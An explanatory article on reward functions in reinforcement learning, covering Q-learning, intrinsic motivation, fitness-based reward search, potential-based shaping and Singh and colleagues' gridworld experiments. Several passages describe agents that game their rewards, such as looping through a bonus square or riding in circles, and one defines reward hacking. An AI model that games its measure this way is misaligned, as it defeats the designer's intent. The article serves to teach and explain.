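# Intrinsic and learned reward functions in reinforcement learning

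## Reward, critic and fitness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts, receives a number that scores what just happened, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of that number. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. In most engineering work, a person writes this rule to fit the task, such as one point for winning a game of backgammon, and the theory takes it as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the framework is motivated by reward in animals but does not specify the source or nature of the rewards.

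Animals inherit their reward functions. Sugar tastes good and burns hurt because of the animal's nervous system, which its ancestors passed on because it helped them survive and breed. Programmers can imitate this process by giving agents different reward functions, letting each agent learn from its reward for a whole simulated life, and keeping the reward functions whose agents score well on a separate measure, called fitness. Because the agent learns from reward but is judged by fitness, the two can conflict, and much of the subject concerns what happens when they do.

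### A small gridworld

In a simple example, a simulated forager starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid of squares, and a piece of food lies in the top right. The forager's state is the square it occupies. Its actions are north, south, east and west, and walking into a wall leaves it where it was. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. The reward function returns 1 for the move that reaches the food and 0 for every other move. Reaching the food ends the attempt and puts the forager back at the start.

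Mathematicians call such a set-up a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next. In this example, what the forager can do from the centre square doesn't depend on how it got there. The property would fail if the food moved to a different corner after every meal and the forager could see it only from the food's square, because the corners the forager had just found empty would also matter.

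The agent tries to maximise its discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ the reward for the one after, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the shortest route to the food, which takes four moves and earns its reward on the fourth, has a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. A six-move detour earns the same single reward later, so its return is about 0.59.

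A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from each state under a given policy. Under the best policy, the two squares beside the food have a value of 1, squares two moves away have 0.9, squares three moves away have 0.81, and the starting corner has 0.729. A forager that knew these values could reach the food by moving to a square with a higher value at each step.

At first it knows none of them. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, has the agent keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the agent revises one entry:

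Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

In this update, s′ is the square where the forager landed, b ranges over the actions available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. If every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the entry for the last move rises to 0.5 the first time the forager reaches the food. The next time it follows the same route, the second-to-last move earns no reward, but its entry rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, because the move after it now has an estimated value of 0.5. Over repeated attempts, the estimates spread backwards from the food to the start.

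The agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one, since it might otherwise settle for the first route that worked. If it keeps revisiting every entry and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the optimal values, though not necessarily within a short lifetime.

All of this assumes that one number per move can express the goal, which does no harm in the case of a forager with one piece of food. Researchers call a general form of this assumption the reward hypothesis, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

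### Where the critic sits

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows an agent sending actions to an environment, which returns states and rewards. The critic, the component that computes the reward, is part of the environment. This works for backgammon, where the rules determine who has won, but it is misleading for animals, because their environment doesn't give them a numerical reward.

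In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek present a redrawn diagram that splits the environment in two because, as they put it, "The critic is in an animal's head." The external environment is the world beyond the skin. The internal environment is everything inside the organism except the part that learns from reward, including muscles, blood sugar, memories and the critic. It receives sensations from the external environment and turns them into a state for the learning agent, while the critic issues a reward signal. The agent sends back a decision, which the internal environment turns into an action, for instance by contracting a muscle. The internal environment and the learning agent together make up what one would ordinarily call the animal.

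*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) follows the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz in distinguishing rewards, which are objects or events, from reward signals, which neurons in the brain produce. The r in a reinforcement learning algorithm is a reward signal. When a thirsty dog drinks, its reward signal depends on both the water and the thirst. Other reward signals need no outside event, and Barto gives the example of recalling a memory.

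Every reward signal an animal gets is therefore internal, including the one that follows a pat on the head. This follows from where we choose to draw the boundary when describing the animal, so no experiment could overturn it. (Barto grants that the boundary between an organism and its surroundings may be hard to define.) Redrawing the boundary does not change the mathematics, and Q-learning runs as before. It is useful because the state now has an internal part and an external part, so a critic can respond to hunger, or to how far an event departs from what the animal's memories led it to expect.

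Engineers often use "agent" loosely to mean the whole robot or program, which can include a critic. In the strict sense, the critic is outside the agent, because a learning algorithm that could set its own reward at will would have no task left to learn.

The adaptive critic is a different component from the critic, despite the similar name. In actor-critic methods, the agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and an adaptive critic, a learned value function that predicts future reward. When a move raises the predicted return, the rise acts as a reward, so the agent can learn before it reaches the food. In the gridworld, the critic gives a reward of 0 for a step into a square two moves from the food, while a trained adaptive critic values that square at 0.9. Further experience can correct an error in the adaptive critic, but a change to the critic changes the problem itself. If the critic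 rewarded reaching the centre square instead of the food, a good learner would stop going to the food.

Psychologists distinguish primary reward from secondary reward. Primary reward works through mechanisms that evolution built in. Secondary reward, such as a click that has regularly come before food, gets its effect from the primary reward it predicts. The critic supplies primary reward, and the adaptive critic learns secondary reward.

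### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other external reward, and he called what drove them "intrinsic motivation". The finding was hard to reconcile with the theory of Clark Hull, who traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through secondary reward. On Hull's account, a monkey should like puzzles only if they had previously led to something like food.

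Barto reviews evidence that intrinsic reward is primary rather than secondary. Under some conditions hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and rats will cross electrified grids to reach a new one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploring with the relief of some need. A secondary reward also loses its effect unless it continues to be paired with the primary reward it predicts, but the chance to explore stays rewarding without such pairing. On this evidence, intrinsic reward comes from the critic in the diagram.

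Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can't be separated by whether they start inside or outside the animal. Barto describes an experiment in which Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food and then tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. Those rats slowed down immediately, before they had any chance to find the food less rewarding, so how strongly even food motivates an animal depends on its internal state. Curiosity, in turn, usually needs an external object, such as the puzzles given to Harlow's monkeys.

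The definition of intrinsic reward took some time to settle. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, began from the psychologists' idea of behaviour that someone engages in for its own sake. Barto and Şimşek proposed a more technical distinction, in which extrinsic reward comes from a function written for one specific problem and intrinsic reward from a function meant to help with a wide class of problems. The later papers replace this distinction with a continuum. Barto, Singh and Lewis take this view in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue for it at length in a later paper also titled *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A reward's place on the continuum depends on how directly the rewarded behaviour serves fitness. Eating lies towards the extrinsic end, and play lies towards the intrinsic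 end because the causal chain from play to offspring is long and uncertain. Singh and colleagues add that even sex only predicts evolutionary success, so strictly speaking every primary reward is linked to it only indirectly.

This account gives no cut-off between intrinsic and extrinsic reward, and nobody can place a reward on the scale without first defining fitness and the agent's environment. In practice, people use "extrinsic" for reward tied directly to the task or to fitness, and "intrinsic" for reward given for activities such as exploring or handling objects, which help only later.

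### Fitness and the two loops

Fitness is a score for an agent's whole lifetime. Singh and colleagues define it as a function that takes the agent's complete history of observations and actions and returns one number, with almost no other restriction. In the forager example, a lifetime is 1,000 moves and fitness is the number of meals eaten. The discount factor is part of the learning algorithm and is not used to calculate fitness, so a meal on move 990 counts as much as a meal on move 10.

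A perfect forager would eat every four moves and finish with a fitness of 250. A learner scores lower because fitness covers its whole life, including the early period when it forages badly. Suppose one forager eats nothing for its first 600 moves and then always takes the shortest route, while another does the same after only 200 moves. Both end with the same policy, but the first has a fitness of 100 and the second has 200.

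A reward of 1 per meal is here a fitness-based reward function, because it rewards the agent for each gain in fitness and for nothing else. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Barto quotes, asked why people value anything besides descendants when evolutionary success depends only on descendants. They answered that someone who fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do best by valuing descendants alone, but someone without that understanding can do better by also valuing intermediate things such as eating. The forager also lacks that understanding, so a small reward for entering squares it has not visited lately might lead it to the food sooner. Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learning agent the highest expected fitness across the environments it may face.

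Finding a good reward function takes two searches, one inside the other:

```
OUTER LOOP: choose a reward function
    put a fresh agent in an environment
    INNER LOOP, until the lifetime ends:
        the agent acts
        the critic computes the reward
        the agent updates its Q-table
    compute the fitness of the whole lifetime
    use that fitness to choose the next reward function
```

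A real search scores each reward function by its average fitness over several environments. Each new agent starts with a blank Q-table, so only the reward function carries over from one agent to the next.

The outer loop selects rewards that help across many lifetimes, while the inner loop learns the details of a single lifetime. Suppose the food stays in one corner throughout a lifetime but may be in a different corner in the next. A reward for heading north-east would help some foragers and ruin others, so the outer loop would not favour it. A reward for eating helps them all, and each forager can learn the right corner for itself. Barto expects evolution to work the same way, with animals finding a particular place rewarding only if generation after generation fed there.

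The outer loop takes a lot of computation. Even for a forager on nine squares, trying a hundred candidate reward functions in twenty layouts each takes 2,000 lifetimes and two million moves. Some methods reduce this computation by adjusting the reward function while the agent is still learning, as well as between lifetimes.

A genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding, is one of many search methods that can drive the outer loop. It begins with a population of perhaps fifty reward functions, each a short list of numbers (the rewards for eating, entering a new square and hitting a wall). In the evaluation step, an agent lives out its life with each candidate as its reward function, and the agent's fitness becomes the candidate's score. Selection picks parents, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. Recombination makes a child from two parents, for instance by copying the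 first number from one and the remaining two from the other, and mutation makes small random changes to some of the child's numbers. The children replace most or all of the old population, and the cycle repeats until scores stop rising or the computing budget runs out. The algorithm uses only the scores, so it works even where fitness has no usable derivative, but it is not guaranteed to find the best candidate.

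### Where errors enter

A designer who sets up both loops begins with an intention and writes a fitness function to capture it. The outer loop turns the fitness function into a reward function, and the inner loop turns the reward function into behaviour. Each of these steps can lose part of the designer's intention.

Reward can conflict with fitness. Suppose the critic also gives a reward of 0.3, as encouragement, whenever the forager enters the square just to the left of the food. From that square, a meal is worth 1, while stepping out and back in forever is worth 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9³ × 0.3 + …, or about 1.42. A forager that learns perfectly will keep moving back and forth and never eat. Barto and Şimşek warn that intrinsic rewards in effect redefine the problem, and that the agent may pursue them at the expense of its task. Singh and colleagues saw a milder case in simulated agents that had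 to open boxes to get at food. With some reward functions, the agents kept the boxes open more of the time than with the best one, but did not take the time to eat.

A fitness measure can also fail to capture what the designer intended. Suppose the designer wants a forager that finds food anywhere but tests it only with food in the top right corner. The outer loop may then select a reward for moving north and east. This reward agrees with measured fitness and the agent learns it well, but the resulting behaviour is useless in any other layout. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns high measured reward or fitness through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the measure. Natural evolution has no such gap between fitness and intention, because nobody chose reproductive success as a stand-in for something else.

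Finally, the learned behaviour may not maximise the reward. The agent may not live long enough to learn, or its state may leave out something that matters. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent rewarded only for eating ate less than one that moved at random. It got stuck because it planned with a faulty model of its world, which predicted food where the agent had found some before.

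A designer can often tell these failures apart by looking at reward and fitness together. Low reward suggests a fault in the learner. High reward with low fitness points to the reward function, and high fitness with a disappointed designer points to the fitness function. The diagnosis is harder when one fault offsets another. Singh and colleagues gave their stuck agent an additional reward for actions it had not taken recently. Although this bonus doesn't directly contribute to fitness, the agent then ate far more than the random agent. The same bonus could make a learner that already explored well waste time.

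## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The forager that shuttled in and out of its bonus square was made up, but Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met the same problem in practice. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates from the action the agent actually takes next and spreads each correction back over earlier moves. Balancing alone was hard. They counted it as learned once the agent stayed up for 1,000 seconds, and the longest path in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres.

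An agent that falls over so soon will hardly ever reach a distant goal by luck, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it along the way. Researchers call this shaping, after the psychologists' practice of training an animal by rewarding successive steps towards a trick. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. They report that it then rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

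The arithmetic is easier to follow in a corridor. Suppose an agent starts at the closed end, ten squares from a goal that pays 10 and ends the attempt. The designer adds 1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away, and the discount factor is 0.99. Walking straight to the goal earns ten bonuses and the prize, worth about 18.7 after discounting. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which comes to

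1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The best policy scores slightly higher, at about 54, by walking to the square beside the goal and going back and forth there. From that square, turning back is worth almost 50, compared with 11 for finishing, so an agent that learns this policy never finishes.

A prize above about 49 would fix this by making it best to finish. With a discount factor of 0.999, though, the prize would have to exceed about 499, and in a more complicated task the designer may have no way to work out the threshold. The designer could also penalize steps away from the goal, but would then have to choose the size of the penalty.

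### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general answer. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which would normally be higher for states that look closer to success. Each move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the task reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

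To see why, add up the discounted shaping reward over three moves:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtracts the same discounted amount when the agent leaves, so the sum telescopes and everything between the first and last terms cancels. After T moves the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the agent goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero and −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it started, so shaping moves the return of every policy from that state by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

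In the corridor, let the potential be minus the number of squares to the goal, so that it is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns −0.99 × 9 + 10, or 1.09, and stepping back loses 0.90. The loss comes one move later, so it is discounted, and the round trip gains 1.09 − 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.2. Repeated forever, these gains add up to 10. An agent that walks straight to the goal also collects 10 in shaping, and it gets the prize as well, worth about 9.1 at the start. A cycle can generate shaping reward, as this one does, but it can't raise the total. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions against the common claim that a cycle generates none.

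Klassen sets out the proof for problems with chance in them. It starts from the equation that defines the optimal action values, in which E stands for the average over possible next states:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_b Q\*(s′, b) ]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + F(s, s′) + γ max_b ( Q\*(s′, b) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the defining equation for the shaped problem, and its solution is Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the best action remains the best. A similar identity holds for any fixed policy, so a near-optimal policy falls short of optimal by the same margin after shaping.

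In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus for transitions without the potential-based form may produce suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is always safe.) In the corridor, for example, a designer who knows that the prize is 60 can safely use the one-sided bonus of 1. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that lacked the potential-based form.

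### Choosing a potential

The theorem permits any bounded potential, including a useless one. Klassen points out that the optimal value function itself would make learning easy. In the three-by-three grid, where the discount factor was 0.9, a forager two moves from the food would then earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.9, or 0, for stepping closer, and 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17, for stepping away. It could choose correctly by looking a single move ahead. (Using the values themselves as rewards, instead of their discounted change, can bring the loops back.)

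Designers don't know the optimal values before learning, so they have to guess. Ng and colleagues tested rough guesses on a grid where each step gave a reward of -1 and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8, going in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that a step towards the goal would make about 0.8 squares of progress on average, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Agents learned faster with this potential, or with half of it, than without shaping.

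A harder grid required the agent to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the state recorded which flags it had. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to finish the whole task. With t at 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with every flag. A flat bonus of 8 per flag would have much the same effect, but shaping with the potential also subtracts 8 when a flag is lost, so an agent would gain nothing by dropping a flag and picking it up again if the task allowed it.

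### When the attempt ends

If an attempt ends at move T, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish. Its size depends on when and where the attempt ended, which the agent can influence. The usual fix is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

Suppose the designer of the corridor forgets this and gives every square, including the goal, a potential of −20, which carries no information about the task. Each move now earns 0.99 × (−20) + 20, or 0.2, so the agent keeps collecting a small reward for as long as it avoids the goal. Never finishing is worth 20, while walking straight to the goal is worth about 11. If the goal's potential is 0 instead, the final step earns 20 in shaping, every route collects the same discounted total from shaping, and only the prize makes one route better than another.

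Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing further, and that the potential there be zero. Tasks with a time limit need similar care. Bahrpeyma adds that a designer who learns the potential from data must explicitly set it to zero at the absorbing state, since training won't reliably do so.

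The potential must also depend only on the state and stay fixed, and F must use the same discount factor as the agent. None of these conditions concerns fitness, so if the task reward conflicts with fitness, potential-based shaping will preserve the conflict.

### A head start in the Q-table

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learner can get the same benefit without any extra reward. One learner receives the shaping reward and starts with a table of zeros. The other receives no shaping reward, but each entry in its table starts at the potential of the corresponding state. If both learners have the same experiences, every update changes the two tables by the same amount.

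Suppose the potential is minus the distance and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first step down the corridor, the shaped learner receives a reward of 1.09, so its entry moves halfway there, from 0 to 0.545. The other learner receives no reward, but it moves from a square it values at −10 to one it values at −9. Its update target is 0.99 × (−9) = −8.91, which is 1.09 above its old estimate, so its entry also rises by 0.545.

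Wiewiora proves by induction that the match continues. Φ(s′) is the same for every action in the next state, so it comes out of the maximum in the Q-learning update and has the same effect as the other learner's shaping reward. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), and any rule that picks actions by the differences between a state's entries treats them alike. Such rules include taking the highest-valued action, taking a random one with probability ε and the highest-valued one otherwise, and soft-max, which favours higher-valued actions without always choosing the highest. The result extends to Sarsa and related methods.

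Potential-based shaping acts like an initial guess at the value of each action, which the agent revises as it learns. Under the conditions in which Q-learning converges, the agent ends up with the same policy whatever the guess was. A good guess can still greatly shorten learning, but an agent without enough time to learn the best policy may do better with a reward that changes which policy is best.

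A bad guess can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that the time needed to reach a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are below the optimal ones. Optimistic starting values keep it polynomial when moves have predictable effects. In the corridor, where the true values lie between 9 and 10, minus the distance to the goal is a pessimistic potential. An agent that bumps into the end wall stays ten squares from the goal and earns 0.1, so a greedy learner may keep bumping. Adding 20 to the potential of every square except the goal turns that reward into a penalty of 0.1. Both potentials leave the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma cites experiments with neural networks in which shifting the potential by a constant measurably improved shaping, though in the idealised theory the shift makes no difference.

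For small problems, Wiewiora advises setting the initial values in the table and skipping the shaping. That doesn't work when the state is continuous, like the bicycle's lean and steering angle, because there is no table. Bahrpeyma warns that the equivalence between shaping and setting initial values may also fail with neural networks, or with action rules that depend on the absolute size of the values. The theory of when shaping speeds up learning is much less complete than the theory of when it is safe. Laud and DeJong offered one account in 2003, based on the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. They showed that when shaping makes this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task.

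### Shaping that changes during training

Many newer methods revise the shaping reward while the agent learns. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), for instance, belongs to a line of work that refines the shaping term from learned values. Bahrpeyma's survey collects what is known about such cases, and its starting point is a theorem that Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012. The guarantee survives a changing potential if the shaping reward is

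F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential in force at move k. The agent must get credit on arriving in a state under the same version of the potential that it will pay on leaving. The potentials must also stay bounded, and terminal states still need a potential of zero.

Suppose a potential rewards novelty, and a square's potential drops from 5 to 3 the moment the agent enters it. If the shaping reward uses the old potential on arrival, it adds 0.99 × 5 when the agent enters and subtracts only 3 when it leaves. After discounting, the visit yields a net gain of 1.98, so a policy that visits more such squares gains more. Using 3 on arrival removes the gain.

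Even with the right pairing, Bahrpeyma argues, the scope of the guarantee depends on what makes the potential change. If the potential follows a timetable, adding a clock to the state is enough. If it depends on how often the agent has visited each square, the state can include those counts. But if it depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored experience, the state has to include the learner itself, and a guarantee about that much larger process does not establish that the best policy in the original task is unchanged. Designers of learned potentials might easily claim that it does. This extension of the theorem is Bahrpeyma's own and appears in a single-author survey.

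Replay, in which many agents store old moves and learn from them repeatedly, causes a further difficulty. If the designer recalculates an old move's arrival term with the current potential but leaves its departure term unchanged, the cancellation fails. Recalculating both terms this way temporarily restores the fixed-potential form, but the agent then faces a series of slightly different problems as the potential changes. The theorem doesn't establish how well a neural network will learn from rewards that keep changing.

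Curiosity bonuses usually aren't potential-based, but a designer can let them fade. In the corridor, finishing becomes the best policy once the bonus per step drops below about 0.2, though the agent still has to unlearn its old habit. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues proposed subtracting each bonus by the end of the attempt, with the deduction increased to offset discounting. A bonus of 1 on the first move would lead to a deduction of about 1.11 ten moves later. This preserves the optimal policies if the correction at each move uses only bonuses already received.

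In 2025 they proposed a different correction, which uses the agent's current value estimates to stop a bonus from making a worse action look better than the best one. It doesn't require attempts to end, and it lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does. Bahrpeyma reports that on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that demands long exploration, the correction kept the benefit of curiosity, while earlier potential-style corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. The correction's guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

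## Choosing a reward function by the fitness it produces

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which matters for an agent that will eventually learn that policy. Many agents never do, because their lifetimes are too short or because they can't remember something they need. The optimal reward function, which Singh and colleagues first defined in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, is chosen only for the fitness of the agent's actual behaviour during its lifetime, so the policy that would maximise the reward can be a bad one.

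### The optimal reward equation

In their later paper, Singh and colleagues wrote the definition as an equation. With slightly simplified symbols, it is

r\* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E_{M ∼ P} E_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(h) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here h is the history of one whole lifetime, and F(h) is its fitness. A(r) is the agent A with reward function r, and ⟨A(r), M⟩ is the distribution of histories that can result when that agent lives in environment M. The inner E averages fitness over the possible histories in one environment, and the outer E averages over environments drawn from a distribution P. The arg max selects the reward function with the highest average fitness from the set of candidates, R.

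For the forager in the three-by-three grid, A is the Q-learner with its learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate. P might place the food in any of the three corners away from the start with equal probability, and F is the number of meals eaten in 1,000 moves. R could contain every combination of a reward for eating and a bonus for entering neglected squares. F doesn't include the bonus, so a combination that has it can be selected only if it leads to more meals.

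Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, restates the equation for an engineer designing one agent. Standard practice uses a single reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide its learning, and Sorg separates these two uses. If the candidate set R includes the fitness-based reward, the best candidate's expected fitness is at least as high as that reward's.

The best candidate can have higher fitness because an agent often fails to maximise its reward. The bonus for neglected squares may help a forager that is still learning, even if a perfect learner would do worse with it.

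The guarantee covers only the true optimum r\*, which Singh and colleagues did not claim to find. They tested a finite list of candidates and estimated each one's fitness from a sample of lifetimes, so the top candidate's score may be partly due to luck. A candidate that narrowly beats the fitness-based reward in 200 sampled lifetimes could lose to it in the next 200. Singh and colleagues reply that their argument requires only reward functions that give an advantage, not the best possible ones.

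The guarantee also concerns an average, so r\* may do worse than the fitness-based reward in some of the environments in P, and it may fail badly in environments outside P. Changing the agent's exploration rate makes it a different agent, which may have a different r\*. (Reward overfitting is the extreme case, where a reward function works well only with the learner on which it was tuned.)

### Food and water

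Singh and colleagues first tried the idea in a gridworld called Hungry-Thirsty, which later experiments reuse. Walls with gaps divide a six-by-six grid into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water is in another, and their locations stay fixed during a lifetime but can change between lifetimes. Eating relieves hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

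The agent was a Q-learner that lived for 75,000 steps and sensed its position, its hunger and its thirst. A reward function assigned one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 such functions. The best one gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for every step spent thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had some penalty for thirst, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. With a fitness-based reward, water gains value only after many updates have spread value back from the food, whereas a thirst penalty makes drinking raise the reward immediately.

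Some reward functions rewarded avoiding thirst so much that the agent ate too little, although it was free of thirst far more of the time than under the best reward function. For instance, if the reward were 0.5 whenever the agent was not thirsty and 0 otherwise, the agent could earn the most reward by standing at the water and drinking.

The measured benefit depends on the baseline. The simplest fitness-based reward gives a positive number for eating and 0 otherwise, and it did very poorly. The best fitness-based reward gives a small negative number for hunger instead. Because the Q-table starts with values close to 0, the value of each unsuccessful action falls below those of untried actions, which the agent then tries. Singh and colleagues' best reward function also beat this stronger baseline, so optimistic starting values don't fully explain its advantage.

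### Opening boxes before there is food

In a second gridworld, called Boxes, Singh and colleagues kept the four rooms but put the food in two boxes, each in a different corner. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one time step, and the agent must eat during that step because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Every meal adds 1 to fitness.

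The experiment had two conditions. In the constant condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000.

The reward could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of each box, but not on its position. Singh and colleagues tested all 54,000 combinations on a coarse grid of possible rewards, trying several learning rates and exploration rates for each and keeping the best result. With 200 sampled environments per combination, the step condition alone would take 216 billion moves for each setting of those two rates. Faster methods use genetic search or adjust the reward by gradient ascent during the agent's life, as *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) does.

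The search produced these reward functions:

| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
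| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function favours half-open boxes. A box is half-open only immediately after the agent has opened it, so this in effect rewards opening boxes. In the step condition, the reward for a half-open box is still negative, but −0.01 is better than the −0.05 a hungry agent gets at other times.

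This difference matters most before any food exists. With the fitness-based reward, the agent gets −0.01 at every step of the first half of its life, whatever it does, so it has no lasting reason to prefer one action to another and doesn't learn to seek out the boxes. With the best reward function, every opening is worth 0.04 more than an ordinary step. The agent therefore learns where the boxes are and how to open them, and can use that knowledge almost immediately when food appears. Singh and colleagues report that this agent's fitness grew at a nearly constant rate after step 10,000. With the fitness-based reward, fitness grew slowly at first because the agent still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

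Agents with the best reward function also learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, which is longer than the average trip between boxes, so running back and forth gives higher fitness in most layouts.

An agent that has just opened a box can use the next step either to eat or to set off for the other box. Agents using the reward functions mentioned earlier could therefore keep both boxes open more of the time by eating less.

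Singh and colleagues designed Boxes to illustrate their theory. They chose the closing probability so that visiting both boxes would be advantageous, and they let the reward depend on the state of the boxes to see whether a reward for playing with them would emerge. The experiment shows that selection for fitness can produce such a reward, but not how often it would do so in environments not designed for the purpose.

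### A planner that keeps checking an empty square

The agent mentioned earlier, which got stuck because it planned with a faulty model, showed the largest gain in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Its world is a three-by-three grid in which each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see the worm only when they are on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

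This agent builds a model of its world by counting how often each outcome has followed each action in each state. At every step it computes the best policy for that model and takes that policy's action for the current state. It treats its current observation as the full state, even though it could use recent observations to keep track of which corridors it has already found empty.

Singh and colleagues compared three versions in 200 sampled environments:

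| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Before its first meal, the planner with the fitness-based reward has no reason to prefer any action, so it wanders until it finds a worm. Suppose it finds one on its fourth entry to a square. Its model then gives a 1 in 4 chance of a worm on every entry to that square, even right after it has eaten there. The agent has never found food anywhere else, and under its model untried actions have no effect, so it keeps stepping out of the square and back in. Each failure lowers the estimate, to 1 in 5 and then 1 in 6, but never to 0. The new worm stays in another corridor until it is eaten. An average of 1.09 worms is about what one would expect from an agent that eats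 once and then gets stuck.

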